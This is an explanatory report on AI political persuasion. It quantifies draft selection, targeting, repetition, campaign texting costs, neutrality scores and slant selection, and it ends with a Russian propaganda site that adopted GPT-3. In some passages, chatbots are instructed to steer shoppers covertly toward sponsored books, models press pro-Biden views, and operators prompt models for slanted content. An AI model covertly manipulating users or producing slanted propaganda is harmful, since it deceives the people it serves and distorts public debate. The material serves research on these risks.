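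However, the largest gain over a single best message came when Tappin's team measured how different people responded to fixed advertisements and assigned the advertisements accordingly, instead of relying on a writer's guess. Most of these tests did not use that method. At the $2.50 per respondent that Hewitt and colleagues assumed, testing on 23,000 people would cost about $57,500, which a large campaign could afford. A model could also write drafts for each group, which might increase the differences in which messages work best for which groups, and targeting depends on those differences. None of these experiments combined AI drafts with testing on that scale, so their small average gains don't rule out a larger one on a divisive issue.

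### Choosing whom to contact

A campaign with only one message can still gain by choosing who receives it. Suppose it can afford to send message A to half of the electorate. It would persuade 3 of every 100 people it contacted if it chose them at random, and 5 of every 100 if it contacted only younger voters. If the campaign could afford to reach everyone, leaving out older voters would reduce the number of people persuaded, unless the message turned older voters against the campaign's position.

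Some messages may persuade some people and alienate others. *Machine learning reveals how personalized climate communication can both succeed and backfire* (2021) used 11 characteristics to predict how people would respond to a climate advertising campaign. The predictions clearly correlated with the effects observed in separate test samples. The campaign tended to backfire among white, middle-aged people and worked best among younger, non-white people. An average across everyone would combine gains in one group with losses in another. A campaign could avoid some of those losses by not contacting the people it expects to alienate.

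Companies have better data for targeting messages than campaigns do. Ebbes, Ascarza and Netzer (2026) analysed field experiments with nearly half a million customers and found that unobserved differences between customers explained about two-thirds of the variation in how they responded. Targeting with their model increased revenue on average, by more than 10% in some settings, and meant contacting far fewer people. Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News that a seller can see whether someone bought a product, but reliable information about people's political attitudes and votes is much harder to get.

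In AI persuasion, choosing the audience also seems to matter more than personalising the conversation. In the institute study, participants who initially disagreed moved 62% more than the average participant, while personalisation added about 5%. But people who disagree have more room to move on the scale, and they may be the wrong audience for a campaign seeking signatures. When Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had AI models promote real petitions, existing supporters supplied most of the extra signatures.

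## Repetition and reach: from one exposure to a campaign's total effect

Selection and targeting raise the effect of a single exposure. A campaign can also contact people repeatedly and reach more of them. How much these steps add depends on how quickly persuasion fades and how many people take in the message.

### Hearing the same thing again

People tend to rate a statement as more true if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 366 results from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, they estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a typical rating for a repeated statement is higher than about 64% of the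 ratings for new ones. The effect varied a lot between studies, partly depending on the type of statement and the instructions people got when they first saw it.

The second time people see a statement raises its perceived truth more than any later exposure. In experiments that showed people trivia statements up to 27 times, perceived truth kept rising, but roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from 9 exposures to 27 added only about as much as going from 1 to 3.

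People have more reason to resist political messages than trivia statements. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) reviews the few experiments that repeated partisan news. In one, a second exposure moved attitudes further, but by less than the first. In another, repetition added nothing. Repetition can also backfire. In a study described by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 845 people were repeatedly shown climate messages. Those who viewed scientific authority favourably became more likely to support action on climate change, while those who viewed it unfavourably found the messages exhausting and became less likely to support it.

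Baum and colleagues tried to measure accumulation with 7,393 Americans who could read articles on legalising marijuana in two survey waves a week apart. They found signs that the effect of one article could last a week or more, but concluded that properly testing whether the effects of two articles add up would take unrealistically many respondents. A second article's extra effect is probably small. If it is a third of the first article's effect, detecting it with the same confidence takes about nine times as many people. Nearly 40% of this sample had also dropped out by the third wave. The lack of clear evidence for accumulation is therefore only a weak reason to think it doesn't happen.

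### How fast persuasion fades

Several of the AI experiments surveyed participants again later.

| Study and persuader | Time since exposure | Share of the immediate effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Institute study, GPT-4o conversation | One month | 36% to 42% |
| 2025 framework paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet conversation | Five weeks | 57% |
| 2025 framework paper, three-minute video of a teacher | Five weeks | 56% |
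| Debater study, AI conversation | Five to ten months | 14% |
| Debater study, human persuaders | Five to ten months | 5% (not distinguishable from zero) |

The figures from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* are for an index of three questions on immigrants' access to college funding. On the single question about in-state tuition, support initially rose by about 13 percentage points and was still about 5 points higher a month later. Roughly 40% of the effect therefore lasted, which is closer to the 36% to 42% that Hackenburg and colleagues found in the institute study.

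AI persuasion doesn't seem to fade faster than human persuasion. But effects on behaviour may be less durable than effects on opinion. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants in their fundraising experiment a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the professional canvassers had a detectable effect.

### Why repeated exposure levels off

A simple model shows what fading does to a campaign that keeps contacting the same people. Let a be the effect of one exposure and r the share of any effect that survives until the next one. Just after the first exposure the total is a. Just after the second it is a + ra, because part of the first effect is still there. After n exposures,

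total = a(1 + r + r² + … + r^(n−1)) = a(1 − r^n)/(1 − r)

As n grows, r^n shrinks towards zero and the total approaches a/(1 − r). At that level, each new exposure only replaces what has faded since the last one.

The second column of the table shows where the total levels off if 39% of an effect remains after a month, the middle of the institute study's range, and the loss is steady. The last column also assumes that the campaign can persuade at most ten times as many people as its first message does, and that each exposure works only on people the campaign hasn't already persuaded.

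| Time between exposures | Share surviving (r) | Highest total, relative to one exposure | Highest total if the pool of persuadable people is limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 39% | 1.6 times | 1.5 times |
| One week | 80% | 5.1 times | 3.6 times |
| One day | 97% | 32 times | 7.8 times |

Repetition can therefore take a campaign's total effect well past a limit measured on a single exposure. In the simple model, ten weekly exposures have 4.5 times the effect of one. But the figures for frequent contact are probably too high, because the model assumes that the tenth message works as well as the first, at least on people who are still persuadable. The experiments on repeated news suggest that even the second message often works less well than the first.

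The model understates how long effects last. If effects kept shrinking to 39% of their previous size every month, almost none of the AI's effect in the debater study would have remained after ten months, yet 14% did. Fading seems to slow down over time, so a small part of each exposure's effect may last long enough to add to the effects of later ones. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly suggest that the consequences of AI persuasion may depend on how often people talk with AI.

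### Several conversations and several voices

Experiments with more than one AI exposure have not supplied the missing numbers. In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian adults talked with the same model about the same topic once a week for four weeks, and after each conversation they reported how much it had changed their views. The data can show how those reports changed from week to week, but the study had no comparison group that talked about the topic only once and came back at the end. The models were instructed to point out fallacies in the participant's reasoning and keep to the subject, and they had no fixed stance to argue for. The study also illustrates how hard it is to expose people repeatedly, since only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four sessions.

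A campaign could also repeat its message through many accounts at once, so that the message seems to come from independent people. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, put 127 people in group chats with three GPT-4o agents. In some chats, all three agents disagreed with the participant throughout. In others, only one did. In a third group, one disagreed at first and the other two later joined it. On factual questions, opinions changed fastest and most when all three disagreed from the start. On questions of value, such as policy preferences, the differences between the groups were smaller and less consistent.

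This is only weak evidence that several voices persuade better than one. No participant talked with a single agent, and the clearest results are for how far opinions moved, whether toward the agents' position or away from it. Some participants held more firmly to their views because the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, which made them suspect coordinated pressure. How the agents behave may matter more than how many there are. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reports that people changed their attitudes more after watching another AI agent accept an argument partway through the conversation than after watching one that kept resisting.

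### The cost of getting a message to people

Every participant in a laboratory experiment receives the message. Outside the laboratory, a campaign's total effect is the number of people who take in its message multiplied by the average effect on each person. The 2025 framework paper centres its analysis on this calculation. It found that a chatbot and a campaign video were about equally persuasive when people had to sit through them, then compared what each would cost per persuaded voter.

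The researchers first asked 12 specialists how much of a video's effect survives outside a survey. Their estimates ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used the lowest, 1%, because field experiments usually find very small effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. The video's effect after a month was about 5 percentage points, so they assumed 0.05 points in the field. At 5 cents per view on YouTube, persuading one person would cost $100.

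For the chatbot, they tried to recruit people themselves. They spent $199.74 on Facebook and Instagram-style ads through Meta that invited people to chat, and got 55 conversations. A second ad offered $1 to take part, and a third estimate used the survey site Prolific. In all three cases they assumed the full 5-point effect would hold.

| | Cost per exposure | Cost per persuaded person, as published | Cost if 14% of the effect survives in every case |
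|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | $100 | $7 |
| Chat, unpaid, through Meta | $3.68 | $74 | $526 |
| Chat, paid $1, through Meta | $2.64 | $53 | $377 |
| Chat through Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | $341 |

The published comparison makes chatbots look cheaper only because it cuts the video's effect by 99% but doesn't cut the chatbots'. If both effects are cut by the same percentage, at any percentage, the video is about 50 to 70 times cheaper. Even if the chatbots kept their full effect, the video would be cheaper than all three chatbots as long as it kept more than about 2% of its own.

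Applying the same discount to videos and chatbots somewhat understates the chatbot's effect, though. Much of a video's lost effect comes from viewers who ignore it, while someone who answers a chatbot is giving it at least some attention. But the researchers found that people recruited through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than people on Prolific did, so the full 5 points is too high. They acknowledge both problems and describe the exercise as a way of setting bounds.

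All these costs are for changing opinions on a policy. They are a poor guide to the cost of winning a vote in a partisan race, which Broockman puts at about $3,000.

On immigration, Chen and colleagues found that newer models had a 1.5-fold advantage over a campaign video, but the video would still be at least 30 times cheaper under equal discounts.

A chatbot's total effect is also limited by how many people are willing to talk to it. Prolific had around 110,000 active users in the United States, so a chatbot that talked with all of them would persuade about 5,500. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the paid invitation and 73 of them (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the invitation to 130 million adults would persuade about 57,000. That is more than the 21,000 the researchers expected from a month of YouTube advertising to 42 million people, but the YouTube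 figure again assumes that only 1% of the effect survives. If 14% survived, the figure would be about 290,000.

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. The gains from selection fit this pattern. Identifying the best of a hundred drafts without error roughly doubles the effect per person, but a campaign can lose much more than that by failing to get people's attention.

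A campaign has to pay for each conversation it starts, but a developer that wanted to influence its chatbot's users would already have their attention. The framework paper cites an estimate of 121 million daily users for six leading chatbots in March 2025.

### What happened when campaigns texted voters

In the 2026 US midterms, some campaigns used AI to hold text conversations with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that Vector Political, a Democratic firm that runs such conversations, sent over 3 million texts and had more than 35,000 individual conversations, or about 1.2 for every 100 texts.

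Suppose each text went to a different person and each conversation had an effect of 10 percentage points, so that one person in ten came to support the candidate. The firm would have persuaded 3,500 people, or 0.12% of those it texted. If it had instead sent three texts to each of a million people, the same 3,500 would be 0.35% of them.

Ten points is a generous assumption for an American race between candidates. *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025) reports that roughly 1 in 10 voters in experiments in Canada and Poland began supporting the candidate the chatbot argued for, compared with 1 in 25 in the United States. At the U.S. rate, Vector's conversations would have persuaded 1,400 people, or 0.05% of those it texted. The experiments measured immediate effects, and some of these would have faded before election day.

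The same calculation applies to small campaigns. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people (1.7%) had a conversation with the AI. Between 16 and 40 of them might have changed their minds.

A more persuasive model could not raise these totals much. Even if every conversation had won over the voter, Vector would have persuaded only 1.2% of the people it texted. The opening text offers more room for improvement. KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026) quotes a Vector partner saying that 5% to 10% of people respond, and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. Convos, another company in the business, advises campaigns to send one sentence, an introduction and a question.

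Message testing suits this step because a campaign sees every reply at no extra cost. If it sent each of two opening texts to 10,000 people, it could usually tell a conversation rate of 1.2% from one of 1.7%. Choosing the better text would increase the number of conversations by more than 40%, about as much as choosing well among several drafts adds to the effect per person. The gain in votes could be smaller, since the extra people who reply may be less open to persuasion.

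### Campaign contact in real elections

The best evidence on real campaigns suggests that their total effects are often close to nothing. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments on campaign contact and advertising with nine of their own, in which a national organisation canvassed voters at their doors. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election is zero. The estimate for television and online advertising is also zero, but it rests on less evidence. The presidential advertisements that Coppock and colleagues tested had a small but detectable effect, though viewers had no choice about watching them.

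Timing explains some of the positive results that campaigns report. Contact many months before an election often changed people's stated preferences when researchers measured them immediately, but the change then faded. The same kind of contact usually had no effect close to election day. Kalla and Broockman argue that by then most voters have heard the arguments they care to remember and have fallen back on their party. In the repetition model, the effect of a new exposure shrinks towards zero when the campaign needs to replace earlier effects that have faded.

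A campaign can't multiply an average effect of zero into a larger one. But that average may include some messages that win votes and others that lose them, so choosing well may still help. Kalla and Broockman's partner organisation ran large experiments early in the campaign to find groups of voters who responded, then concentrated on those groups. This apparently worked, but only in some elections, and it took considerable money and skill. The experiments also measured the effects of messages that campaigns were using at the time, so we can't tell from them whether better messages are possible.

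### Voters' dislike of AI outreach

AI conversations may also lose a campaign some goodwill. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name a political issue they cared about. Each participant then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on that issue and wanted to talk. The campaign would use either a person or an AI chatbot, and aimed either to inform or to persuade.

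In both countries, people judged the AI version less acceptable, less beneficial and more threatening to their freedom to make up their own minds. They also thought worse of the organisation behind it and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. The differences ranged from about 0.2 to 0.6 points on seven-point scales. Yet people were just as willing to take part when they would be talking to a chatbot.

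This penalty is unlikely to make a conversation less persuasive. In the framework paper's first experiment, a chatbot that said it was an AI was as persuasive as one that claimed to be human. The penalty would instead hurt the campaign among the many people who never have the conversation. In the Vector example, the texts would cancel out the gain of 3,500 people if they turned just one in every 850 of the other recipients against the candidate. We don't know whether that happens, because Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured reactions to a description, not votes. Many recipients may also never learn that an AI is involved, since most states don't require campaigns to tell them, according to CBS News.

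### When both sides use the same methods

A campaign's rivals can buy the same models and run the same tests. If two campaigns each win over 0.12% of voters from the other, neither gains votes overall. A field experiment on one campaign would still find a positive effect, because the rival's messages reach the treatment and control groups equally. Adding up such effects would therefore exaggerate how much AI changes the election result.

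But rival campaigns cancelling each other out can't explain Kalla and Broockman's average effect of zero, because their experiments randomised contact by individual, and a rival could hardly aim its reply only at the treatment group. Competition can still reduce the effect on each person. Kalla and Broockman cite research in which emphasising one side of an issue had little or no effect once people had heard both sides.

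The two sides are also rarely equal. Experts told KERA News that Republicans were adopting AI faster than Democrats, and richer campaigns gain more from message testing. Hackenburg and colleagues also note in the debater study that when both sides depend on the same few models, the companies that supply them could tilt a contest by deciding which positions a model will argue for.

### When a small shift is enough

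A small effect can win a close race. Each person who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so a shift of 0.12% of voters changes it by about 0.23 percentage points. Suppose the final margins in 36 toss-up House races, the number in 2022, are spread evenly between a 5-point loss and a 5-point win. A shift of that size in every race would change the winner in about one of them on average. With the smaller American estimate of 1 in 25, changing one seat would take about three elections.

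That could matter if control of the House depended on a single seat. But the calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the rival does nothing, no one resents the texts and the effect lasts until people vote. Kalla and Broockman's results suggest that the real shift could be even smaller in a general election.

But Kalla and Broockman found that campaign contact can have meaningful effects, even close to the vote, in contests without party labels, such as primaries and ballot measures. Voters in a primary can't choose by party, and many know little about the candidates or the proposal, so a new argument can influence them more. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure opinions on policies and leave out party labels, so they resemble a ballot measure more than a race for Congress. If laboratory effects and the gains from choosing the best of a hundred drafts carry over to real campaigns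 at all, they are most likely to do so in these contests.

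## Political slant: neutral on average, slanted after selection

Slant is a consistent lean in a model's answers towards one political side. Developers measure it separately from persuasion, but readers can misinterpret the result in a similar way, by concluding that a model can't tilt a public debate if it is neutral on average. An average can be especially misleading for slant, because left-leaning and right-leaning answers cancel out.

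### How developers score slant

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, measures political bias with pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposite sides, for instance about Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. A second model grades whether the two answers match in depth, engagement and strength of evidence, and the even-handedness score is the average over all pairs, weighted equally. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%) and Grok 4 (96%) and above GPT-5 (89%) and Llama 4 (66%). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models gives 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Both of these figures are for models without a system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation starts.

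OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, based on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to engage without good reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and GPT-5 scored about 30% lower. Emotionally charged prompts produced most of the bias, and the liberal ones produced more than the conservative ones.

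OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That share is low partly because few people ask politically slanted questions. If one response in a hundred were about politics, up to 1% of the political responses could be biased.

Both methods allow one-sided text when the user asks for it. Anthropic's prompts include requests for persuasive essays, and a model that writes an equally strong essay for each side can get a perfect score. OpenAI counts one-sided coverage as a fault only if the user didn't request it. Mythos 5.1 improved partly by responding more evenly when users asked it to convince them of a position. A higher score can therefore mean that campaigns on both sides get equally good material. That is a reasonable aim for a tool that everyone uses, but it doesn't limit the slant of what any one campaign publishes.

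### What outside tests find

The Washington Post asked six models political questions and recorded whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* report the results. In the last two columns, a left-only answer counts as −1, a balanced one as 0 and a right-only one as +1.

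| Model | Left only | Both sides | Right only | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 17% | 3% | −0.77 | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% | 0% | −0.43 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 93% | 0% | −0.07 | 0.26 |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 27% | 33% | −0.07 | 0.85 |

Gemini and Grok had the same average slant, but nearly three-quarters of Grok's answers were one-sided, compared with 7% of Gemini's. A person who kept only the answers they agreed with would collect plenty of one-sided text from Grok, whatever their politics.

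The test was small, probably about 30 questions, since GPT-5.5's single right-only answer made up 3% of its total. Much of the variation in Grok's slant may also be between topics. The Decoder notes that Grok gave only right-leaning arguments on trans rights, although it leaned left on many other issues. A publisher who can choose which topics to cover can exploit this variation, but someone who needs a left-leaning answer on trans rights may not get one from Grok however often they ask.

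These results look worse than the developers' own partly because the Post recorded which arguments a model offers, whereas Anthropic checks whether it serves both sides equally well. The choice of grader could also matter. In The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, Campbell Brown of the start-up Forum AI accuses developers of "grading their own homework". Her firm's study of more than 3,100 questions found that biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left and those from Grok leaned mainly right, but the study relied on the firm's own AI grader.

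Anthropic checked its grader against GPT-5, and the two agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% for human graders. Their overall results differed most for Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the prompt asked.

### Keeping the most slanted tenth

Suppose a grader scores answers from −1 (entirely left-leaning) to +1 (entirely right-leaning). A model's answers to one question follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. An evaluator would call this model neutral. A right-wing website has the model write many answers and publishes only the 10% that lean furthest right.

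The top share p of a bell curve averages φ(z)/p standard deviations above the mean, where z is the cut-off that a share p exceeds and φ is again the curve's density. For the top tenth, z is 1.28 and φ(z) is 0.175. The published answers therefore average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, which is a slant of 0.35.

| Share of answers the website keeps | Average slant of what it publishes |
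|---|---|
| All | 0 |
| The most right-leaning half | 0.16 |
| The most right-leaning tenth | 0.35 |
| The most right-leaning hundredth | 0.53 |

A left-wing website using the same method would publish text averaging −0.35. The two sites' combined output would still average 0, but few people read both.

In the best-of-N formula, selection adds to a positive average effect. Here the average is zero, so the slant of the published text depends entirely on the spread, which a neutrality score does not measure. If the standard deviation were 0.05, the top tenth would average only 0.09, and the neutrality score would describe what people publish fairly well.

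People can probably select for slant by eye much better than for persuasion. Campaign professionals are poor at predicting which message will change minds, but most readers can see roughly which way an article leans. If an editor's ratings correlated at 0.7 with the true slant, the tenth of articles they published would still have an average slant of 0.25. Some users will also select without meaning to. Someone who regenerates an answer until it leans at least 0.1 their way will, on average, need about three attempts and end up with a slant of 0.23.

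Selection is often unnecessary, because anyone who wants one-sided text can ask a model for it. Claude refused only 3% to 5% of the prompts in Anthropic's 2025 test, so asking usually works and takes less effort than sorting through drafts. Selection matters more when a model hedges, or when a publisher wants to present the text as what a neutral AI wrote without being asked to take a side.

### A small lean that reaches everyone

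A chatbot's slant can also matter when nobody selects among its outputs. Suppose a chatbot leans 0.02 to the right in every political answer, and influence is proportional to slant multiplied by the number of readers. With 100 million users, the chatbot would have almost six times as much influence as a website that publishes text with an average slant of 0.35 to a million readers. A rival website can offset the first one, but the chatbot pushes all its users in the same direction. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises this concern about writing assistants, since many people may use the same biased model.

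*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the arrival of Fox News in 1996 led 3% to 8% of its viewers to vote Republican. A lean of 0.02 is presumably much weaker than a partisan channel's, so its effect per person should be far smaller.

A neutrality score works well for detecting a constant lean. If answers have a standard deviation of 0.2, about 800 of them are enough to detect a lean of 0.02 80% of the time, provided the grader is unbiased. The choice of topics can still hide a lean that varies by topic. Suppose a model leans 0.3 on one of 150 topics and nowhere else. Its average lean is 0.002 if all topics are weighted equally. If that topic accounts for a tenth of the political questions people ask before an election, the answers they see lean by 0.03 on average, which is fifteen times as much.

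### What slanted output does to readers and writers

To test whether slanted answers change decisions, Fisher and colleagues had 299 American Democrats and Republicans talk with a version of GPT-3.5 given liberal, conservative or neutral instructions. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money between four services, asked the model for feedback and then revised their budget. Democrats who talked with the conservative model cut the share for education by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked with the liberal model cut the share for public safety by 6.6 points and raised the share for education by 5.0.

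About 54% of the people who talked with a slanted model noticed the slant, and they seemed to be influenced about as much as those who didn't. The study had only about 50 people from each party per version, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

Text that scores as balanced can still have a one-sided effect. In another task, participants learned about unfamiliar policies, such as the Lacey Act, a wildlife-protection law. On the policies that liberals usually support, the neutral model moved members of both parties in the liberal direction, and the liberal model moved them no further. Perhaps a plain explanation of such a law is enough to make it sound sensible.

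The slant in that experiment came from instructions. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) comes closer to testing models' own leanings. Three models consistently expressed pro-Biden views in conversations with American voters, whatever the voter's starting position. Among neutral voters, shifts in preference correlated with how far the answers leaned towards Biden. This is weaker evidence that the answers caused the shifts, because voters who were already warming to Biden may have asked questions that drew more favourable answers.

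A slanted model also affects the people who write with it. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an autocomplete assistant set up to argue for one side. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that these participants were twice as likely as people writing without AI to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, and more likely to hold that opinion afterwards. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports similar shifts in two further experiments with 2,582 people.

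*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers the explanation that writers using an opinionated assistant spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more evaluating and developing the ones it suggests.

People who use autocomplete are selecting among outputs, since they can ignore any suggestion. In these experiments, their choices did not remove the slant, and their own opinions moved towards it. The people running the website in the worked example know in advance what they want, but a person without a firm view may end up choosing what the model already tended to write.

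### What an operator's instructions can do

An operator is a company that builds a product on someone else's model and writes the model's standing instructions. The clearest measurement of an operator's influence comes from a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue of about 5,500. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books on display as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

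| How participants found a book | Share choosing a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

The headline comparison, 22.4% against 61.2%, is between groups that used different interfaces. The instruction alone raised the figure from 26.8% to 61.2%, or 34.4 percentage points. Only 22% of the people in the 61.2% group reported noticing any bias. The five models tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, did not differ reliably, so the instruction mattered far more than the choice of model.

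When the models were instructed to persuade, they wrote 67 more words about each sponsored book and added warnings to their descriptions of the others. Those warnings were the strongest predictor that a sponsored book would be chosen. Without the instruction, the models described sponsored and other books in nearly identical language, so an evaluator who tested them that way would have found almost no slant.

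A choice of cheap book is easy to influence, and people hold firmer views about politics, so the 34 points can't be used to predict effects on votes. But instructions and settings also change the political slant that evaluators measure. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* describes a study in which the design studio Convovo asked models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races in the 2026 midterms. Through the developer interface that operators use, Grok 4.7 named Republicans in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol named Democrats in 97%. The consumer apps at first declined to answer the same question. Instructions can also reduce slant. Stanford Graduate School of Business, summarizing work by Andrew Hall and two co-authors, reports that a small change to the prompt made users see many models as more neutral.

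### Which causes a neutrality score covers

Slanted text can therefore have three causes, and a neutrality score mainly measures the first.

| Cause | Who controls it | Does a neutrality score cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own lean | The developer | Yes, for the topics and settings tested |
| The operator's instructions | The company that deploys the model | Only if the evaluator tests those instructions |
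| The user's selection | Whoever publishes the text | No |

Anthropic tests its models both without a system prompt and with the one from its own app, which tells Claude to be even-handed. Operators can replace that prompt, and Anthropic says in a footnote to its 2025 results that they may configure Claude to reflect their own values, within the company's usage policy.

Most of the experiments on people test slant that comes from operators' instructions, because researchers usually create a slanted model by telling it to take a side. None of these experiments randomly assigned readers to see either all of a neutral model's answers or only the most slanted ones. The figure of 0.35 therefore describes only the text, and nobody has measured how much more the selected answers would move readers than the average answer does. They might even move readers less, if obvious bias puts them off. The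 closest evidence is the GPT-3 propaganda experiment, but all its articles on a topic were meant to argue the same side, and the researchers selected them by how many readers agreed rather than by how slanted they were.

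## What real campaigns and influence operations show

The clearest record of a real operation adopting AI comes from DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet. The BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed it in December 2023 as part of a Russian influence operation. Its journalists were invented, and its main purpose was to give fabricated stories a source that looked respectable. One story claimed that Ukraine's President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress. The rest of the site was filler that made it look like a working newsroom, and the operators eventually used AI to produce much of it.

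### A propaganda site that switched to AI

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, downloaded a nearly complete archive of the site before its exposure and analysed the 22,889 articles it posted from April to November 2023. They traced every article posted before 20 September to a small group of other sites, mainly the right-wing outlet The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, from which the operators had copied almost word for word. From 20 September on, searches for the articles' wording found no matches, although many articles still shared facts, quotations and pictures with stories that other outlets had published the same day. One article from 20 September contained a leftover note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

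Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level after the switch. Output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used earlier, busier months as their baseline to avoid exaggerating the increase. They can't rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time.

The site also began to use a wider range of sources. An operator who copies articles needs ones that already have the right slant, but a model can add it. Leftover notes show that the operators wanted a cynical tone about NATO and the US government, or text that favoured Trump over Biden. They could now rewrite stories from Fox News and translate Russian state media. Coverage of guns and crime increased, even after Wack and colleagues allowed for the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

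Their main measure of topic range, entropy, rose from 0.29 to 0.45. Entropy is 0 for an article on a single topic and higher for one that mixes several. The researchers averaged it over articles, so the rise shows that individual articles mixed more topics. That isn't quite the same as the site covering more topics, since a site with one article on each of 28 topics would score 0.

The operators used AI for selection too. They had a model score possible source articles, and some of its explanations were accidentally left in the published text. An article about alleged abuses at the US tax agency scored 75 because it could affect public trust in government. But the scores rated the importance of source articles, and there is no sign that anyone measured how well the finished articles persuaded readers. The explanations also come only from articles the site published, so they don't show how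 many it rejected.

To compare persuasiveness, Wack and colleagues randomly picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it. They analysed answers from 880 American adults, who rated how much they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible the site was. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially. The older, copied articles raised it slightly more, but the difference was within the margin of error. Credibility ratings differed by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the reported p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.04, so a large loss of credibility is unlikely, at least for these 20 articles.

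An evaluator who measured only the effect per article would have found no gain from AI at DC Weekly, even though the site was publishing more than twice as much. This is the best evidence so far that a real operation can use AI to raise volume without lowering quality. The study has no data on how many people read the site, so it isn't evidence that the site persuaded twice as many people.

Influence operations could reach huge audiences before language models existed. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that Russia's Internet Research Agency had 400 people producing almost 1,000 items a week at its height in 2016, and that its content reached 126 million Facebook users. DC Weekly averaged about 660 articles a week over the eight months, including the months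 of copying. AI could replace much of those 400 people's writing, but a campaign would still need a way to reach an audience as large as the agency's.

### What operators asked the models to do

AI developers can see part of an operation because the operators type their instructions into the developers' products. OpenAI bans the accounts it catches, searches social media for the text they generated, and publishes its findings.

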